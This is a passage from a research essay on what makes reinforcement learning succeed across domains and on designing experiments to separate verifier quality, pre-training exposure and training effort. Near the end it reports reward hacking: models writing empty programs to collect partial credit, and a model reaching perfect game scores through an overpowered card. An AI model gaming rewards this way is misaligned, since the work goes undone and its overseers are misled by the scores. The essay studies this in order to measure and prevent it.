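Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, in which mathematics, code and science are common. On this account, reinforcement learning in any domain can bring out skills the model already has, but in less familiar domains the model has to learn new ones. This explanation agrees with the synthetic experiments, but it is an interpretation, because Cheng and colleagues did not vary pre-training.

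Verifier quality probably doesn't explain which domains benefited from training on other domains. When a model trains on mathematics and is tested on logic, the logic verifier plays no part in its training. The science training examples were also among the harder ones to score, because they required a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier, while logic, simulation and tables used fixed rules.

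A more serious alternative explanation is that mathematics, code and science use the same methods, so practice in one helps with the others. With six domains, a perfect match between familiarity and this kind of transfer would occur by chance one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still if mathematics, code and science are not three independent cases.

It is also unclear what counts as familiar. The simulation tasks ask a model to predict what Python code will output, or which input produced a given output, without running the code. Python is common in pre-training text, but step-by-step predictions of what a program will do may be rare. Simulation would therefore count as familiar if exposure is measured by the amount of text about a subject, but it might not if exposure is measured by examples of the task.

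Even with equal numbers of examples, some domains could have received more compute than others, because each run continued until performance levelled off. Cheng and colleagues also filtered the examples differently across domains. For instance, they kept a science problem only if a stronger model's success rate was at least 50 percentage points above a weaker model's, because the science data and verifier were noisier. They then chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the test tasks, which may have slightly inflated the scores.

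The study shows that reinforcement learning can work outside mathematics and code when suitable problems and verifiers exist. On one kind of logic puzzle that is probably rare in pre-training data, models trained on the full collection could solve problems that the original models failed even with many attempts. Lack of training effort could therefore explain some of the weakness in such domains. But a program or a small model can check the answers in all six domains studied, so the study can't show how much the same effort would achieve in architecture or sales.

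Training in one domain can also harm performance in another. Cheng and colleagues report that models trained to excel at advanced mathematics tests did much worse in other domains. Selecting harder practice problems improved results within a domain but reduced transfer to others. The quality of the verifier may also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which training with noisy rewards lowered a small Llama model's score on a general science test from 73.9 to 43.9. A model's weakness in science may therefore come partly from how its developer trained it in mathematics.

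### What small models and synthetic tasks leave uncertain

The experiments provide much more evidence about some causes than about others:

| Proposed cause | What researchers varied | What the evidence supports | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiability | Random errors, sets of tests and judges | More accurate rewards speed up learning, and exploitable errors can ruin it | Nearly all the tasks have correct answers |
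| Pre-training exposure | Share of the pre-training text | Reinforcement learning needs some prior exposure | Tiny models and synthetic arithmetic |
| Training effort | The division of compute between two kinds of training | The same compute can give different results | No comparison of different amounts across real domains |
| Replayability | Nothing directly | Cheap attempts should compensate for random errors | The argument relies on a formula, not an experiment |

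Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review by Gupta and Joshi that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen, and few train models with more than 32 billion parameters. Results can differ for other models. Randomly reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by only about 4 points, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

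Exploitable verifier errors are probably more dangerous than experiments with small models suggest. A model can exploit a weakness in its verifier only if some of its answers trigger that weakness, and stronger models can produce a wider range of answers. The harmless gaps in the MBPP tests might therefore become harmful with a model that can work out which inputs the tests omit. Stronger models also take on longer tasks, for which thorough tests are harder to write. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for long tasks carried out by AI agents, but no studies of how errors in those verifiers affect training.

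The 1% threshold for pre-training exposure may not apply to large models. Every model in the experiment was trained on a corpus of the same size, so the results can't show whether learning depends on the share of the text or on the amount. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, but if a large model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same 100 million would be only 0.001%. If learning depends on the amount, even fairly obscure professions could be well above the threshold.

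The synthetic tasks may make transfer look easier than it is. A problem about a school and one about a zoo can require the same calculation, so a model that can solve one needs only the vocabulary to solve the other. Knowing how to prove a theorem probably gives a model much less of what it needs to negotiate a contract, so learning a new real domain could require far more exposure than learning a new story setting.

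None of these experiments varied both exposure and verifier reliability, so it is also unknown whether 1% exposure would have been enough with an unreliable verifier. The two causes may well interact. A model with little exposure rarely succeeds, so most of its rewards from an unreliable verifier could be for wrong answers. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and the verifier rewards 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, J is fairly high at 0.8, but only about one reward in 12 goes to a correct answer.

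## Designing a study that could separate the causes

Researchers have mostly changed one cause at a time, on a few kinds of tasks whose results can be checked. Separating the causes requires changing several of them independently, in many domains. Such an experiment is expensive, so it makes sense to start with comparisons that need no new training.

### Four cheaper comparisons

Comparing common and rare programming languages controls for how answers are checked, because the same tests can score a program in any language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models the same 80 problems in Python and five obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python but at most 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has about 2,000 tagged repositories on GitHub, compared with Python's 685,000. The comparison doesn't control for syntax or training effort,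 since the obscure languages are deliberately awkward and developers have no commercial reason to train on them. The result also depends on the test conditions. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), GPT-5.4 could edit files and run its code, and it solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the five languages.

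A study could hold training effort near zero by using puzzles that no developer has targeted, and the answers would still be easy to check. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI won't name so that developers can't prepare for it. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is almost the same test for chess. If models improved much faster at the chess puzzles, developers' preparation would be a plausible reason. However, this comparison doesn't control for difficulty or pre-training exposure, and outsiders can't estimate how much pre-training data covers a game they can't identify.

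Comparing scores within a domain before and after reasoning training holds the domain's features fixed, including how easy its answers are to check. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A study could measure the same change in each domain and test whether it was larger where answers are easy to check. This comparison would not control for other things that changed at the same time, such as spending on compute and on training tasks.

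A study can also hold the domain fixed by comparing developers who started training on it at different dates. Suppose one developer starts training on spreadsheets in January 2025 and its score rises from 30% to 50% that year, while a rival that hasn't started yet rises from 28% to 40%. The estimated effect of the training is 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points. The comparison doesn't control for the developers' reasons for starting, and the early one may have started because its model was already improving faster. The comparison also measures the effect of effort, not verifiability, and requires entry dates, which developers rarely publish.

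### A dated record of training effort

The most useful thing a developer could disclose is a dated record of its training effort in every domain it considered, including those it tried and abandoned. Dates would show whether effort came before or after an improvement. Here is an invented extract, in which J is again the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate:

| | Spreadsheets | Contract review | Building design |
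| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First considered | January 2025 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Training period | March 2025 onwards | April to June 2025 | None |
| Practice attempts | 40 million | 2 million | 0 |
| Grader's J on a sample that people checked | 0.9 | 0.5 | No grader |
| Score in January 2025 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 27% | 24% |
| Reason for the decision | Customers asked for it | Abandoned because the grader was unreliable | Rejected because checking was too slow |

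Spreadsheet performance improved by 25 points after training, but building design improved by 4 points with no training. A better estimate of training's effect is therefore 21 points for spreadsheets and −2 for contract review, or 9.5 on average. Counting only the spreadsheet project and leaving out abandoned ones makes training look more than twice as effective as it was, much as unpublished trials can make a drug look better than it is.

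The reasons would help to show what attracts effort. In this extract, the two decisions against a domain are evidence that developers put less effort into work that is hard to check, while the spreadsheet decision suggests that they put more into work with commercial value. Staff should write the reason down when they make the decision, because it is easy to make up a neater one later.

An auditor could check whether the record is complete by comparing it with the developer's total compute use. If the listed domains account for only 70% of the compute for reinforcement learning, the unlisted 30% may include failed projects.

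### Reporting results without the raw record

Developers are unlikely to publish such a record, for the same reason that Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. An auditor could instead analyse the raw record in private and publish only the estimates. One estimate might be the average gain from ten times as much practice, calculated separately for domains with accurate graders and domains with inaccurate ones. The auditor could publish a list of planned estimates before seeing the data, so that readers would notice if the developer later blocked one.

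Even averages can reveal confidential figures. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer spent an average of $5.0 million per domain across 20 domains, then reports an average of $4.5 million for the 19 domains other than law. Anyone can work out that the developer spent 20 × 5.0 − 19 × 4.5 = $14.5 million on law. To prevent this, the auditor can choose one set of domain groups in advance and refuse to report averages for overlapping or very small groups.

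Pooling records from at least three developers gives more protection. With only two, each could subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's. Waiting also helps, because a record of two-year-old models reveals less about current plans, although it could still show competitors which graders worked.

Random assignment avoids a problem that even a complete record would leave, which is that developers choose their domains for a reason.

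### Building the artificial domains

In a factorial experiment, researchers vary several causes and test every combination. If the causes are verifier quality, pre-training exposure and reinforcement-learning effort, and each is set either high or low, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) have already run part of this experiment. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and tested 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores more for models with more pre-training, so these two causes seem to interact. But the study covered only chess, and the verifier was accurate throughout.

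A fuller experiment needs many artificial domains, say 48, and models trained from scratch, so that researchers know everything in each model's training data. A university team could do this. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters through the whole process, from pre-training on 20 billion tokens to reinforcement learning on puzzles.

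The closest template for the domains is the set of word problems from Zhang and colleagues, in which difficulty and subject can vary independently. Other researchers have published suitable material:

- *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses five kinds of generated task with adjustable difficulty, such as number games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.
- Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, collected 62,231 pencil puzzles of 94 varieties, with a program that checks each step.
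- Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, built a single verifier for programs in almost any language. Adding OCaml and Fortran took them about an hour each, so invented languages should be cheap to add too.

Researchers then adjust each domain until a reference model with a standard amount of exposure solves, say, 20% of the problems on its first attempt. They have to do this before assigning any conditions. If they adjusted the domains after pre-training so that every model started at 20%, they would remove the head start that exposure gives, which is part of its effect.

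### Assigning the causes at random

The two levels of each cause could be:

- Verifier quality: A good verifier rewards only correct answers. A poor one also rewards certain kinds of wrong answer, always the same ones, as real graders tend to do.
- Pre-training exposure: A domain makes up either 1% or 0.3% of the pre-training text. A pilot should confirm that models can still solve some problems at the lower level.
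- Reinforcement-learning effort: The model makes either 200,000 or 20,000 practice attempts in the domain.

The researchers randomly sort the 48 domains into eight groups of six and train eight models. In the first model, each group gets a different condition. In each later model, every group moves to the next condition, so by the eighth model every domain has gone through all eight. Comparing each domain only with itself removes fixed differences in difficulty. Differences between the models also cancel out, because every model applies each condition to the same number of domains.

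All eight models get the same total amount of practice and the same share of text from the artificial domains, about 31%. They should also follow the same training schedule, because a difference in timing could be mistaken for an effect of exposure or effort. Song and colleagues got better results from the same data by mixing the stages of training than by running them one after another.

Before training begins, the researchers publish a plan that names the effects they will estimate, the rules for excluding a faulty domain and the number of training steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language that can check proofs of correctness. The model's score on validation tasks peaked at step 430 and later diverged from the training reward, which kept improving. If researchers could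 choose the stopping point after seeing the results, they could make almost any condition look better.

The test should use new problems, including some from generator settings that were not used in training. It also needs a scorer that was not used in training, because the poor verifier would mark the same kinds of wrong answers as correct. The scorer should record missing answers separately from wrong ones. An outside organisation that audited Epoch AI's chess test found that several versions of Claude often ran out of space before choosing a move.

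### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows the eight conditions, the score that each explanation predicts and an invented set of results for one domain:

| Verifier | Exposure | Effort | If only verifiability matters | If only exposure matters | If only effort matters | If all three are necessary | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | High | High | High | High | High | High | 70% |
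| Good | High | Low | High | High | Low | Low | 40% |
| Good | Low | High | High | Low | High | Low | 35% |
| Good | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | 20% |
| Poor | High | High | Low | High | High | Low | 50% |
| Poor | High | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | 35% |
| Poor | Low | High | Low | Low | High | Low | 25% |
| Poor | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | 15% |

The effect of verifier quality is the average score with a good verifier minus the average with a poor one. In the invented results, this is 41.25 − 31.25 = 10 points. The same calculation gives 25 points for exposure and 17.5 for effort.

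These averages can hide large differences. A good verifier adds 20 points when exposure and effort are both high, but only 5 when effort is low. The experiment needs all eight conditions because, if the researchers changed one cause at a time from the lowest condition, they would conclude that a good verifier adds 5 points.

If verifiability matters only because it attracts effort, the results should be the same as if only effort matters. The researchers set the amount of practice, as in the existing experiments, so the results can't show how developers would respond to a new grader.

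### How many domains the experiment needs

Each domain gives one estimate of each effect, like the 10 points for the verifier above. The estimates will differ between domains, and the more they differ, the more domains the study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect at the 5% significance level:

number of domains = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / average effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. If the effect averages 5 points and has a standard deviation of 10 points between domains, the study needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 5)² = 31.4, or about 32 domains. With six domains, the average effect would have to be (1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / √6 = 11.4 points to be detected with the same power.

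This formula assumes researchers already know the standard deviation. In practice they must estimate it from the same domains, which raises the requirement from 32 domains to 34. The correction matters much more for a small study. With six domains, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more.

Testing three causes also raises the chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent and each uses the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Using a third of that level for each test brings the chance back to about 5% but raises the number of domains needed to 45. The study uses 48 because it is the next multiple of eight.

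Writing more test problems for each domain would barely help. With 500 problems per domain in each condition, random error in the scores raises the standard deviation only from 10 to about 10.1 points.

Nobody knows whether 10 points is a realistic standard deviation. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in five programming languages and found gains of 12 points in Lua, 12 in Julia, 5 in R, 6 in OCaml and 15 in Fortran. The standard deviation of these gains is only 4.3 points, but programming languages resemble each other more than most domains do. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), small models learned one of four puzzles reasonably well and almost nothing about the other three, which suggests that effects could vary much more. A pilot with about ten domains would give a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

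| Standard deviation of the effect between domains | Domains needed to detect an average of 5 points | Smallest average effect that 48 domains can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 10 | 2 points |
| 10 points | 34 | 4 points |
| 15 points | 73 | 6 points |
| 20 points | 128 | 8 points |

The figures in the table include the small-sample correction but apply to a single test at the 5% level.

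Interactions are harder to detect. To find out whether a good verifier helps more when exposure is high, the researchers have to estimate the verifier's effect at high and at low exposure, each from half the conditions, and subtract one from the other. If most of the variation is independent between conditions, the standard deviation doubles from 10 points to 20. Detecting a 5-point interaction then takes about 128 domains, and a study with 48 would probably miss anything much below 8 points.

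### How the experiment could mislead

Domains that look different may depend on the same skill. In *ClassicLogic* (2026), models trained only on Sudoku did well on other puzzle games. Models can also use skill in one domain to solve problems in another. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. Without this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6.

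A hidden skill shared by several domains reduces the number of independent cases. If the 48 domains belong to eight families of six, and effects within a family correlate at 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 14 unrelated domains. The smallest effect the study can reliably detect then rises from about 4 points to 8. Researchers could find such families in advance by training a model on one domain at a time and testing it on all the others.

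Transfer between domains also makes the causes look weaker than they are. If heavy practice raises scores by 20 points in the domains where it takes place and by 8 points everywhere else, comparing domains within a model shows an effect of only 12 points. The researchers could measure this transfer by training a ninth model in which every domain has a poor verifier, low exposure and low effort. If domains with that combination score higher in the other eight models than in the ninth, they must be benefiting from practice or text in other domains.

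A verifier with errors is also a poor substitute for experts who disagree. The researchers could build some domains with no single correct answer. For example, the model might plan delivery routes for 20 simulated judges, who each weigh cost, speed and safety differently. Ten judges would provide the rewards in training and the other ten would score the test. This would come closer to real disagreement, but the judges would still follow fixed rules, whereas two architects may disagree about what a building is for.

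Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, could make the result depend on which errors the researchers plant. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave partial credit to programs that ran without crashing, and their models tended to learn tricks such as writing empty programs. A less obvious error might have done no harm. It would be safer to draw each domain's error at random from a long list and report how much the results differ between errors.

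A separate scorer doesn't rule out this problem. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts at a board game by exploiting one overpowered card. The rules allowed this, but the score no longer measured what they wanted to test, and Epoch AI banned the card. People should therefore read a sample of the answers from every condition.

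### From small models to frontier models

The most serious weakness is that results from small models may not apply to the largest ones. In the *Agnostics* experiments, training on competitive programming problems improved models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but not two smaller ones, with about 1.7 and 3 billion. The researchers suggest that the problems may have been too hard for the smaller models. If they had tested only those two, they could have concluded that practice doesn't work in the programming languages they studied.

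The effects of extra resources can also depend on how capable a model already is. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run its code. More runs helped Claude Opus 4.6 but left the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 near zero. They also gave weaker agents a library of code for generating programs in the obscure languages. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, while Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 instead of 4. Neither experiment involved training, but the effects of practice could easily depend on capability in the same way.

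Repeating the factorial experiment at several model sizes would show whether the effects change with scale. Suppose a good verifier adds 8 points for a model with 100 million parameters, 6 for one with 400 million and 4 for one with 1.6 billion. If that trend continued, the effect would vanish at about 26 billion parameters, and a large developer would gain little from better verifiers. Three sizes are too few to tell whether it would continue, and the benefit might even grow, since larger models may be better at exploiting a poor verifier. Shen and colleagues note that trying many combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning is prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, so a cheaper test is needed there.

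### Randomly delaying training at a large developer

A large developer could run a simpler experiment as part of its normal work. It would list the domains it already plans to train on and pair those with similar scores, graders and commercial value. For each pair, it would toss a coin to choose which domain to start training on now and which to delay by six months. Just before the delayed training begins, it would compare the improvement in the domains it had trained on with the improvement in those still waiting.

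With 40 eligible domains, 20 start immediately and 20 wait. If improvements have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated within pairs, the smallest effect the experiment can detect is about 9 points. If improvements within pairs correlate at 0.5, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 6.6 points. A developer's ordinary training might easily have an effect that large.

How much the developer gives up depends mostly on what it would have done otherwise. If it could have started all 40 domains at once, it loses six months of improvement in 20 of them. But if it has only enough staff to start 20, the other 20 would have had to wait anyway, and it loses only the benefit of choosing the best order.

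For example, suppose starting a domain six months earlier is worth $1 million for the least valuable domain, $2 million for the next, and so on up to $40 million. Starting the 20 most valuable domains first is worth $610 million, and starting a random 20 first is worth $410 million on average, so the experiment costs about $200 million. The developer could reduce this to $50 million by starting the ten most valuable domains immediately, leaving the ten least valuable until later and randomising only the 20 in the middle. That is about 0.5% of what Josh You estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

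The cheaper version has only ten domains in each group and no benefit from pairing, so the smallest effect it can detect rises to about 13 points. Its results also wouldn't cover the most valuable domains, where developers probably put in the most effort. Any domain that makes models safer should be exempt, because a delay there could harm people outside the company.

Training in one group can affect results in another here too. Practice on tax forms may improve a model's work on invoices, which would make the delay seem less important than it is. Staff who want their delayed project to succeed might also add similar tasks to another project. An auditor could check the dated record for such additions.

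Delaying training at random measures the effect of effort. To study verifiability too, the developer could randomly choose which domains get a better grader first, while keeping the amount of practice the same. This would measure the grader's direct effect at frontier scale. To measure the total effect, an outside funder could build graders for 40 kinds of work, release them in random order, and track where developers' effort and models' scores rise. But every developer would have access to the same graders, and the effects of one release might not appear before the next.

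The developer's experiment would also show how far to trust the small models' results. If the factorial experiment correctly predicted the effect of effort on large models, its results for verifier quality and pre-training exposure would be more credible at that scale too, but a badly wrong prediction would leave little reason to rely on them there.
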